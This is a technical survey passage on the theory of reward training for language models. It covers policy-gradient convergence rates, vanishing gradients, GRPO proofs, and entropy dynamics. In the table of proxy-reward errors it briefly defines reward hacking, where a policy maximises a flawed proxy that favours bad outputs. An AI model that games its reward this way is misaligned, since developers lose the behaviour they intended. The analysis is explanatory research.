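| Evolution strategies | From smoothing; low-rank noise adds more | Grows with the number of parameters | Any scorer and many perturbed copies, but no backpropagation |

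## What is proved about convergence under rewards

On average, a policy gradient points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Following it may still not lead to the best policy, or may take too long to be useful. Most theorems about this concern small softmax policies with a separate logit for every choice. Many also assume exact gradients, so the slow convergence that some of them prove isn't caused by sampling noise.

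### Expected reward is not concave in the logits

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits. Its curvature in any direction v equals the variance of v_i when i is a random token with probabilities p_i, and a variance can't be negative. (In the network's weights, the loss is still non-convex.)

When the goal is to maximise, the convenient property is concavity, the mirror image of convexity. Expected reward lacks this property even with two outputs. Let the right output earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and let w be the right output's logit minus the wrong one's. The expected reward is the probability of the right output,

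p = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

The value of p is 0.001 at w = −6.9 and 0.5 at w = 0. A concave function would be at least 0.25 at the midpoint, w = −3.45, but p is only 0.03 there, so p is not concave in w. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves non-concavity for a problem with several steps, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can occur even with a single choice.

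In the single-choice problem, the expected reward J is not concave in the logits, but it has no suboptimal local maxima. The gradient for logit i is p_i(r_i − J), and p_i is positive for any finite logits, so all the components can be zero only if every output has the same reward. However, the surface has large, nearly flat regions. If good outputs are unlikely, the gradient is tiny, no matter how good they are.

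### Two outputs with exact gradients

In the two-output problem, reward training raises the right output's logit at rate p(1 − p) and lowers the other at the same rate. Cross-entropy training, with the right output as the target, moves each logit at rate 1 − p. The gap therefore grows as

dw/dt = 2p(1 − p) under reward

dw/dt = 2(1 − p) under cross-entropy

With a small learning rate ε, one unit of time is 1/ε steps. The rates differ only by the factor p, the chance that the policy produces the right output.

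Both equations can be solved exactly. Under reward, w + sinh w grows by 1 per unit of time, and under cross-entropy, ½(w + e^w) grows at the same rate. Starting from p = 0.001, the policy takes about 506 time units to reach one half under reward and about 4 under cross-entropy. Starting from p = 10⁻⁶, it takes about 500,000 under reward and 7.4 under cross-entropy. For small p, the time is roughly 1/(2p) under reward and ½(1 + log(1/p)) under cross-entropy.

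Once the probability of the right output passes 0.5, cross-entropy is barely faster than reward training. Going from 0.5 to 0.999 takes 506 time units under reward and 502 under cross-entropy, and in both cases the remaining error shrinks like 1/(2t). Reward training is therefore slow at the start, when the right output is rare, and about as fast as supervised training at the end.

A starting probability of 0.001 isn't extreme for a language model. If an output depends on ten successive choices, each with even odds of being right, the probability that all ten are right is about 0.001. The calculation also understates how long reward training takes, since a real policy with p = 0.001 would have to generate about 1,000 outputs, on average, to get one correct output to learn from.

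### Convergence to the global optimum, without a deadline

In general reinforcement learning theory, a policy chooses an action in each of a sequence of states. For a language model, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token. Agarwal and colleagues first study tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every action in every state. A reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

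Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy converges to the highest possible expected reward from every state. They assume exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, a learning rate of at most (1 − γ)³/8 and a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability. For γ = 0.96, the limit on the learning rate is 0.000008.

Showing that the gradient vanishes is not enough for the proof, because each component of the gradient contains an action's probability times its advantage and can shrink to zero when a good action becomes extremely rare. Agarwal and colleagues first show that the expected reward from every state never falls, so it must approach a limit. They then assume that some action still has a positive advantage in that limit, and derive a contradiction from how the logits would have to diverge.

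The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that convergence time could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states. The condition on starting states also matters. In an example from Mei and colleagues, training never visits some states, so those states get no gradient and the policy can stay wrong in them forever.

Language model training uses neither tabular logits nor full coverage of states. The model uses the same parameters for all contexts, so an update for one prompt can change the outputs for another, which can't happen in a tabular policy. Developers also start generation from a set of prompts, not from every possible partial text.

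### The constant in the 1/t rate

Mei and colleagues supplied the missing rate. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1 and a unique best output, they prove that

‖∇J‖ ≥ p* (r* − J)

where r* is the best reward and p* the current probability of the output that earns it. This resembles the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which makes a differentiable loss converge geometrically, but it is weaker in two ways. The factor p* changes during training and can be tiny. The squared gradient is also bounded by the square of the gap r* − J, not by the gap itself, so the guaranteed progress dries up sooner as the gap closes.

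Mei and colleagues show that the curvature of the expected reward is at most 5/2. By the descent lemma, a step with learning rate 2/5 then raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/5. If c is the lowest value that p* takes during training, one step shrinks the gap δ = r* − J to at most δ − c²δ²/5. The reciprocal 1/δ therefore grows by at least c²/5 per step, and after t steps

r* − J ≤ 5/(c² t)

If the policy starts with equal probabilities for K outputs, c is at least 1/K, so the bound is 5K²/t. That is useful for ten outputs and meaningless for the roughly 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens. A pretrained model starts from a much better distribution, but the bound still depends on the probability of the best output. (If several outputs tie for the best reward, a similar argument uses their total probability.)

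The bound can be very loose. In the two-output problem with p = 0.001, it guarantees a gap of one half after 10 million steps. The exact solution reaches that gap in about 1,270 steps at the same learning rate.

How quickly a policy converges depends on its starting probabilities. Mei and colleagues trained a policy on three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it was close to the optimum after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the output worth 0.9, whose probability had grown faster at first because the policy produced it more often than the best output.

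They also prove that, with a learning rate of at most 1, the gap after t steps is at least Δ²/(6t) for large enough t, where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. A better analysis could therefore improve the constant for this algorithm, but not the 1/t rate.

### A problem that takes exponentially long

When a task takes several steps, the constant can become enormous. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of H + 2 states with four actions each. One action moves a step towards the only reward, at the far end, and the other three move back. The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If the forward action has a probability below ¼ in every state and the chain is long enough, the gradient's norm is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000, that is less than 10^−119, although the policy is far from optimal.

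Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove that softmax policies have a similar problem even under favourable conditions. Their policy starts with equal probabilities for all actions, training starts from every state equally often, and the gradients are exact. For γ above 0.96, a learning rate ε below (1 − γ)²/5 and a large enough number of states S, there is a problem in which the average gap stays above 0.07 for at least

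(c_1/ε) S^(2^(c_2/(1 − γ)))

steps, where c_1 and c_2 are positive constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, and it appears in the exponent of an exponent. No state in the problem has more than three actions.

Convergence is slow because of credit assignment along a chain of states. The best action in one state depends on how well the policy already acts in later states, so learning in that state is delayed until the policy improves in the later ones. Li and colleagues show that a state's convergence time is at least about the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it in their numbering. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state ten places after it takes at least about 1,000^7.6, or 10^23, steps.

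This example rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence for the plain softmax policy gradient, even with exact gradients and a uniform start. The asymptotic theorem still holds for it, but convergence takes too long to be of practical use. The example is an infinite-horizon problem constructed as a worst case, so it doesn't predict the training time of any language model.

### Entropy, log barriers and natural gradients

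An entropy bonus can help avoid the flat regions by keeping probabilities from getting too small. It adds τ times the policy's entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, to the expected reward. In the two-output problem, the bonus multiplies the growth rate of the gap w by 1 − τw, which exceeds 1 while the right output is less likely than the wrong one.

Mei and colleagues prove that with an entropy bonus of weight τ, exact gradient ascent converges geometrically instead of at the rate 1/t. However, the bonus changes the optimum to the softmax of the rewards divided by τ, so worse outputs keep some probability. To remove this bias, Mei and colleagues suggest using the bonus at first and switching it off later. The geometric rate also depends on the smallest probability that any output has during training, so convergence can still be slow in practice.

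A log barrier is a stronger remedy. It adds to the objective a multiple λ of the average log-probability of all actions, which falls without limit as any probability approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with this term, a small enough gradient means the policy is nearly optimal. When the gradient is that small, every action with a positive advantage must have a probability of at least half its uniform share, so the gradient can't be small merely because a good action has a tiny probability. The number of steps then grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the effective horizon and the accuracy, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the starting states cover those that an optimal policy visits.

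The natural policy gradient keeps the same objective but multiplies its gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. This matrix is the average of (∇log π)(∇log π)ᵀ and measures how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. For a tabular softmax policy, the multiplication cancels the factor p_i, so each logit changes in proportion to its advantage alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, from a uniform start and with a large enough learning rate, the method comes within δ of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²δ) steps. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

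The table gives the time to reach p = ½ in the two-output problem, with τ and λ both set to 0.1.

| Update | Time from p = 0.001 | Time from p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 506 | 500,000 |
| Expected reward with entropy bonus | 320 | 220,000 |
| Expected reward with log barrier | 42 | 111 |
| Natural policy gradient | 7 | 14 |
| Cross-entropy | 4 | 7 |

Developers can choose a different learning rate for each method, so the growth from one column to the next is more informative than the figures within a column. The entropy bonus hardly changes this growth, because its gradient also shrinks almost in proportion to p. The log barrier and the natural gradient make the growth logarithmic, but the log barrier also introduces a bias, so the two-output policy ends at p = 0.95 instead of 1.

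None of these remedies carries over easily to language. Almost all token sequences are nonsense, so a term that protects every output mostly protects bad ones. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model avoids that problem but doesn't speed up early training, because its gradient is zero at the start. Later, it pulls the right output back towards its original probability.

Other proofs relax the tabular assumption or change the update. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends geometric convergence to policies built from features that meet certain conditions. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) proves global convergence for a variant designed to leave near-deterministic policies faster, assuming every state stays reachable and the optimal policy is unique. For policies that can't represent every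 distribution, Agarwal and colleagues bound the error of a natural-gradient method. Part of that bound reflects how badly the policy's features approximate the advantages, and it remains however long training runs.

### What sampling changes

The natural policy gradient looks clearly better than the plain one when gradients are exact, but Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that sampling can reverse the ranking. In their single-choice setting, the policy draws one output per step and observes that output's reward without noise. To estimate the rewards of all outputs from this draw, they divide the observed reward by the drawn output's probability and set the other estimates to zero. The resulting estimate is correct on average.

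Suppose a good output has a reward of 1 and a fair one 0.5, both start with a probability of one half, and the learning rate is 1. If the policy draws the fair output first, the natural gradient raises its logit by 0.5/0.5 = 1, and its probability rises to 0.73. A second fair draw raises the logit by 0.5/0.73 = 0.68 and the probability to 0.84. Every further fair draw adds at least 0.5 to the logit, so the chance of drawing the good output shrinks geometrically. With a probability of about 24%, the policy never draws the good output and converges to always producing the fair one.

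The plain policy gradient shifts probability toward the fair output more slowly. Over the same run of fair draws, its steps shrink as the fair output becomes more likely, so the good output still has a probability of about 1/n after n draws. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy is certain to draw the good output eventually.

Mei and colleagues prove that, with sampled gradients, the plain softmax policy gradient converges to the optimum in probability, and its expected gap from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, up to a constant. They also prove that the natural policy gradient with sampled gradients has a positive probability of converging to any given output, including the worst. The same is true of a method that divides the gradient by its length, although that method converges geometrically when gradients are exact.

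This reflects a trade-off that Mei and colleagues prove for any method that learns only from its own samples. Such a method can reach the optimum with certainty, but one that converges faster than a rate of 1/t must sometimes fail to reach it. They propose running several copies with different random draws, so that at least one is likely to end near the optimum.

The theorems assume positive rewards, and the example uses no baseline. Subtracting 0.75 from both rewards would make each draw of the fair output lower its logit, so the policy could no longer converge on it. With more than two outputs, a baseline may not prevent this, because a fair output can score above the average until the policy draws the best one. Mei and colleagues also leave open how much of their analysis holds for noisy rewards, such as those from human raters.

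### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a result that applies directly to neural language models. For a single prompt and rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 L_out G_θ s^(2/3)

where L_out is the output length in tokens, G_θ is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs. If rewards for a prompt barely vary, the expected gradient for that prompt vanishes, even if all the rewards are bad.

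The exact gradient is the average of (r − J)∇log π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its length is at most s times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π. In the two-output problem, p(1 − p) is exactly s², so the gradient shrinks faster than the theorem's bound. Razin and colleagues also show that PPO has the same problem at the start of each batch, when the new and old policies are the same.

Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than each prompt's gradient separately, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

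Razin and colleagues tested the effect with PPO on GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models from 2019 and 2020. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the model was supposed to answer questions about a text but often continued the text instead. PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all did worse than PPO's default settings.

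After supervised fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled prompts for 40% of the usual steps, reward training reached 96% of the reward it reached after full fine-tuning. This is probably because a few examples make the model produce some good outputs, so the rewards vary somewhat.

These comparisons can't separate vanishing gradients from poor exploration, since a model that never samples a good output also has nothing to reinforce. So Razin and colleagues ran smaller experiments with classifiers, where they could calculate the exact gradient by scoring every label. They first trained the classifiers so that, for some inputs, the label later rewarded had very little probability. Even with the exact gradient, reward training failed to learn these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly. For linear models, they prove that the learning time is at least of order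 1/s² with reward training and at most of order log(1/s) with supervised training, consistent with the two-output calculation.

The experiments are old by the standards of language models and didn't use rewards learned from human feedback. The theorem doesn't depend on model size, but the problem arises less often with a stronger starting model because there are fewer prompts on which all its outputs fail.

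GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation enlarges these small gradients. If groups are very large and the constant that prevents division by zero is negligible, the multiplier in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) makes the gap in the two-output problem grow at a rate of 2√(p(1 − p)). The time for p to rise from 0.001 to one half then falls from 506 to about 32, and the time to rise from one in a million to one half falls from 500,000 to 1,000.

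Real groups are much smaller, and most of the gain from normalisation disappears. At p = 0.001, about 99% of groups of eight contain no right output, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that such groups have no reward gradient. In the two-output problem, the gap grows on average at twice the expected standard deviation within a group. For rare successes and groups of G outputs, that is √(G − 1) times the rate without normalisation, or only 2.6 times for groups of eight. Raising p to one half would take about 190 time units from 0.001 and about 189,000 from one in a million.

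### Convergence proofs for GRPO

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, preprint, April 2026) presents a convergence theorem for GRPO. The theorem covers models that process images and text, use tools and receive a reward with several parts, such as correct formatting and a correct answer. It bounds the average squared gradient over T steps by a constant divided by √T. The constant includes the initial gap in the objective, the gradient noise divided by the group size, and a term for the KL penalty.

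This guarantees only a small gradient, not a global optimum, which is an especially weak guarantee for reward training. In the two-output problem at p = 0.001, the squared gradient of the expected reward is 0.000002, so a policy that fails 99.9% of the time already meets a fairly strict threshold for a small gradient.

The argument follows the standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex losses. Adams and colleagues assume that the objective is smooth and that the gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance. Clipping violates the smoothness assumption because the gradient of the clipped objective jumps to zero where a ratio reaches its limit. The clipping limit appears in the theorem's conditions but not in its bound. Adams and colleagues leave non-smooth objectives to future work.

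Adams and colleagues don't derive how normalisation affects the average gradient either. They assume that the estimate is unbiased for GRPO's own objective.

That objective depends on the old policy as well as the current one, yet the proof adds up improvements from step to step as if it were one fixed function. Whenever the two policies are the same, the reward part of the objective is exactly zero, because the advantages in each group sum to zero.

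In experiments on a synthetic task, Adams and colleagues fitted the decline of the gradient's length and found exponents of 0.48 to 0.50, close to the 0.5 that they say the theory predicts. But their theorem bounds the squared length by 1/√T, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.25 for the length itself. The measured decline is faster, which is consistent with an upper bound but doesn't confirm the theorem's rate.

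*TIC-GRPO* (2025) treats clipping more carefully. Just after the policy generates a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping is inactive. The proof bounds how far later steps on that batch can drift from this starting point. The theorem for original GRPO again bounds the average squared gradient, so it has the same weakness for policies that rarely succeed. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) leaves clipping out of its simplified version of GRPO.

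Clipping may affect the path of training more than its endpoint. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that any policy where the plain update stops is also a stopping point of the clipped update. In runs with exact averages, clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, yet every run converged to the same policy as the plain update. The paper does not establish what clipping does during that early phase, or what happens when developers take several steps on one finite batch and the later steps start fitting its noise.

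## Which outputs gain and lose probability

Every update in reward training moves probability from some outputs to others. Small softmax models show that an output's reward alone does not determine whether it gains probability.

### The logit equation

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a policy with one prompt, a finite list of outputs and a fixed feature vector φ(y) for each output y. The output's logit z_y is the dot product of φ(y) with the parameters. With exact gradients and a very small learning rate, the logit changes at the rate

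dz_y/dt = π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_{y′≠y} π(y′) A(y′) φ(y′)·φ(y)

An output therefore moves its own logit by its probability times its advantage. It also moves the logits of other outputs, in proportion to how similar their features are to its own. If the feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the sum disappears and the equation becomes the softmax gradient, probability times advantage.

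If every pair of outputs instead has the same similarity ρ, all the logits move 1 − ρ times as fast and nothing else changes, because the products π(y)A(y) sum to zero. Similarity therefore changes which outputs gain or lose probability only when it differs between pairs.

A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability. The softmax gives

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) (dz_y/dt − Σ_{y′} π(y′) dz_{y′}/dt)

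so an output gains probability only if its logit grows faster than the average logit, weighted by probability.

### Attraction to a mediocre output

Suppose a policy has three possible outputs with orthogonal feature vectors: a bad one with probability 0.60 and reward 0, a mediocre one with probability 0.39 and reward 0.5, and the best one with probability 0.01 and reward 1. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.39 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.205. The last column shows what happens if the scorer gives the mediocre output a reward of 0 instead of 0.5.

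| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Logit growth | Logit growth if mediocre earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.60 | 0 | −0.205 | −0.123 | −0.0060 |
| Mediocre | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.115 | −0.0039 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.795 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |

The best output has the largest advantage, but its logit grows about 14 times more slowly than the mediocre output's because the policy produces the best output 39 times less often. If the mediocre output receives zero reward, its logit falls and the best output's logit rises.

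In a numerical solution of the equation with the original rewards, the mediocre output's probability climbs to about 99%. The best output's probability rises very slightly at first, as the bad output's falls, then drops to about 0.3% before recovering. It passes one half after about 750 time units (of 1/ε steps each). If the mediocre output's reward is 0 instead, the best output passes one half after about 70 time units. If the best output starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, these times increase to roughly 80,000 and 670.

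A short experiment would give the opposite impression. After 15 time units, the policy trained on the original rewards has an expected reward of about 0.45, while the other policy, judged by the same rewards, is still at about 0.21.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as p, the best output's starting probability, shrinks. The time to get close to the best reward is at least of order p^(−14/13) if the mediocre output earns its true reward, but at most of order 1/p if it earns the lowest reward.

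The proof requires features at right angles, a small enough p, and bad outputs whose combined probability is at most a tenth of the mediocre reward. The example above, with 60% on a bad output, violates the last condition but behaves the same way. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly as p shrinks, and the factor p^(−1/13) is only 2.9 at p = 10⁻⁶. The bound is probably conservative, because in the three-output example the time with the original rewards grows roughly as 1/p².

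The stall differs from the vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues found for prompts whose rewards barely vary from the start. In the example, the reward's variance starts at 0.065 with the original rewards and collapses later, once nearly every sample is the mediocre output. When the mediocre output earns 0, the variance starts at only 0.010.

Similarity between features can remove the trap or make it worse. If all the features have length 1 and the best and mediocre outputs have a similarity of 0.5, the best output's logit grows at 0.0080 + 0.5 × 0.115 = 0.065, about eight times as fast as before. With a similarity of −0.5, it falls at 0.050. Shang and colleagues prove that negative similarity lengthens the stall, and that for some starting policies the best output never takes over, even though some setting of the parameters would give it nearly all the probability.

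They also prove that, under certain conditions on the features, strong positive similarity between a mediocre output and the best one reverses the advice. Raising the mediocre output's probability then also raises the best one's, and a low reward for the mediocre output can prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one. A program that passes half its tests may need only a small fix, or it may use an approach that can never pass the rest, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

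### Harmful, benign and beneficial reward errors

The true reward captures what developers want, but they usually train on an imperfect substitute called a proxy reward. Shang and colleagues use the logit equation to sort the differences between the two rewards by their effect on training.

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Maximising the proxy favours the bad output, which is known as reward hacking |
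| A bad output gets a middling score and starts out likelier than the best one | Harmful | The policy can stall near the bad output |
| The wrong score is below the policy's initial average, and the output isn't the best one | Benign | The output's advantage is negative throughout training |
| The wrong score belongs to a very unlikely output | Benign | The output's contribution is proportional to its probability |
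| A mediocre output gets a low score and starts out likelier than the best one | Beneficial | The policy avoids stalling near the mediocre output |

The reason in the third row holds because the expected proxy reward never falls under exact gradient ascent with a small learning rate, so an output whose proxy reward starts below it stays below it. Other outputs with similar features and high rewards could still raise that output's logit.

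The claim about unlikely outputs needs a time limit. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward. Their probabilities for any set of outputs stay within δ of each other until time T if the wrongly scored outputs start with a combined probability of at most

2δ / (Δ exp(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest error and B the longest feature vector. With Δ = B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about one in a million for T = 1 and below 10^−45 for T = 10. The guarantee therefore covers only brief training. A rare output with the highest proxy reward can still take over later, just as the best output in the example eventually rises from 1%.

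The same error can also fall into different classes for different policies, because the classes depend on the policy's starting probabilities and average reward. Reward models are usually tested by ranking accuracy, the share of human comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred output highest. This test can't account for differences between policies because it uses no information about the policy.

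Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected outputs all score below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 0.6, the preferred output scores 0.3 and the rejected one scores 0.4. The ranking is wrong, but the rejected output has a negative advantage, so training is unlikely to raise its probability.

The comparison of the measures used four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained against each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model served as the true reward. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ranking accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to unlikely outputs didn't help consistently, so the theory's point about rare outputs hasn't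 yet led to a better test.

### When partial credit helps

When an output meets only one of two requirements, a developer can give it half the reward or none. Half the reward seems more informative, but it can also lead the policy to settle on outputs that meet only one requirement.

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formatting or content constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave a reward of 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a reward of 1 only when the output met both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the starting rates were similar, the model tended to learn both constraints under either scheme.

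In some cases with very unequal starting rates, however, models learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. How easily a model learns a constraint depends on more than the constraint's starting rate, and shared features may be one factor.

The exact-gradient theory also understates the disadvantage of withholding partial credit. If fully correct outputs are rare, most groups contain none, and GRPO gets no reward gradient from those groups under an all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues cite work in which, when the model almost never produced a fully correct output, training did better if it started with partial rewards and then switched to all-or-nothing rewards.

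The theory covers one prompt with fixed features. Training a language model can also change how similar two outputs are and affect the outputs for other prompts, which the theory doesn't account for.

### How an update on one prompt reaches others

Take a context, meaning a prompt together with the text generated so far. A policy-gradient step on a token k sampled there pushes the context's logits in the direction e_k − p, where e_k is 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, and p contains the token probabilities. The step changes the parameters, so it also changes the logits in a second context. To first order, that change is

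Δz(second) = α K (e_k − p)

where α is the learning rate times the advantage. K is a block of the neural tangent kernel from the wide-network proofs, calculated at the current parameters (the empirical kernel). It equals J(second) J(first)ᵀ, where each J contains the derivatives of one context's logits, and it measures how similarly the two contexts depend on the parameters. If the two contexts depended on entirely separate parameters, K would be zero and the update wouldn't reach the second context.

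*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits K into two parts. One comes from the final layer, which turns the features h into logits. This part is the dot product of h in the two contexts, multiplied by the identity matrix, so it moves the same tokens up and down in both contexts. The other part comes from the lower layers and can move different tokens in the second context.

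Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between the features using 500 prompts. The average was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B. Suppose an update raises a token's logit by 0.10 in one context through the final layer. In another context with features of the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.61, it raises that token's logit by about 0.06, whether or not the token makes sense there.

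These averages probably don't describe every position in an output. Tomihari used features from prompts only, and the chat format ends every prompt with the same marker. Similarity also varied a lot in the Qwen model, with a standard deviation of 0.32 and a minimum of 0.04.

Tomihari argues that high similarity makes the model more confident in general. The policy mostly samples tokens that already have high probability. If such a token gets a positive reward, the final-layer part raises its logit in every context with similar features, so a token that was already likely becomes more likely.

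This argument explains how an update spreads to other contexts better than it explains why confidence rises. If all outputs earn the same reward, the average update is zero, even if the policy samples its most likely tokens far more often than others. Confidence can therefore rise on average only if likely tokens tend to earn higher rewards. An update that makes a token more likely in one context may also do so in another where that token is unlikely, which can reduce confidence there.

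Because of this split, Tomihari also trained the final layer alone for one epoch, a single pass over the training data, before ordinary reward training. The first stage barely raised the reward, but the next epoch raised it faster than ordinary training did. Since the two-stage method gets an extra epoch, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training order.

### When an update lowers entropy

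The entropy H = −Σ p_i log p_i is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive how it changes when training updates a single token. If the logits change by small amounts δ_i, then to first order

ΔH = −Σ δ_i S_i, where S_i = p_i (H + log p_i)

Raising only token i's logit lowers the entropy H if S_i is positive, which happens when the token's probability exceeds e^(−H). If all tokens are equally likely, each has probability e^(−H), and the entropy does not change.

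A policy-gradient step changes all the logits, by δ = α(e_k − p) for a sampled token k. The change in entropy becomes

ΔH = −α (S_k − Σ p_i S_i)

The toy vocabulary with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 has an entropy H of 0.833, so the threshold e^(−H) is 0.435. Only the first token's probability is above it.

| Sampled token | Probability | S | ΔH/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.282 | −0.142 |
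| Second | 0.245 | −0.141 | 0.281 |
| Third | 0.090 | −0.142 | 0.282 |

When the advantage is positive, sampling the first token lowers entropy and sampling either of the other two raises it, and these effects reverse when the advantage is negative. The last column averages to zero when weighted by the sampling probabilities. Equal rewards therefore produce no average first-order change in entropy, which agrees with the objection to Tomihari's argument.

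If advantages differ, the average change in entropy is minus the learning rate times the covariance between a token's advantage and its S. Entropy therefore falls when high-advantage tokens tend to be already likely under the policy, and rises when they tend to be unlikely. In the example with three outputs, entropy first rises from 0.72 to 0.74 because the most likely output is the bad one. It then falls to about 0.05 as the policy concentrates on the mediocre output.

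Negative advantages can also make a policy more confident. In the toy vocabulary, penalising the third token lowers the probability of both the second and third tokens and raises that of the first. Penalising the first token moves most of its lost probability to the second, the most likely alternative.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for distributions in which several tokens are about equally likely. Penalizing one of them mostly shifts probability to the others. The paper also shows that a confident policy changes little. The probability of a sampled token changes by only about 0.0001α if it starts at 0.99, compared with 0.19α if the token is one of four equally likely ones. The paper therefore argues for teaching a model several ways to solve each problem before reward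 training, so that it has real alternatives to shift to.

Reward training can also reduce variety among equally good outputs. Suppose two correct outputs start at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one at 0.6. The correct outputs have the same advantage, but the logit of the more likely one grows three times as fast. By the time the wrong output has fallen to 1%, the correct ones are at about 0.95 and 0.04, so their ratio has grown from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1. This happens even with the exact gradient, which has no sampling noise. The natural policy gradient, which doesn't multiply each logit's update by the output's probability, would preserve the 3-to-1 ratio.

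### Entropy measurements on language models

The token-level analysis predicts the direction of entropy change well. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, applying only some of the token updates. For outputs with positive advantages, entropy fell when they kept only tokens with positive S and rose when they kept only tokens with negative S. For outputs with negative advantages, the effects reversed. The batch average of S_k − Σ p_i S_i was about a thousand times smaller than the average of S_k, close to the predicted value of zero.

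Wang and colleagues point out that PPO-style clipping can reduce entropy further, because it blocks probability increases for unlikely tokens that would raise entropy. DAPO uses a higher upper clipping limit, which allows more of these increases.

When Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO against a reward model, the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily over six epochs, and sampled outputs became more alike in meaning and style. In a separate test, average first-token entropy after one epoch was 1.52 for high-reward data and 2.44 for low-reward data. Tomihari attributes most of the entropy loss to high-reward samples. But under GRPO, a high reward produces a positive advantage only if other outputs in the group score lower, so the difference must come from something about the two sets of data other than high reward itself, such as how rewards vary within each group.

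*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that RLVR lowers entropy on prompts as well as responses, and that prompt entropy falls faster in the training domain. If the loss covers only generated tokens, the drop on prompts must come through shared parameters, as the neural tangent kernel implies. The faster drop in the training domain would also be consistent with the kernel if those prompts are more similar to the training data by its measure. Models that lost more entropy were also less well calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

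Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a curve relating a model's entropy H to its performance R during training:

R = b − a e^H

The constants a and b are positive and depend on the model and data. Performance reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy falls to zero. Lowering entropy from 0.6 to 0.3 raises performance by 0.47a, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0 adds only 0.35a.

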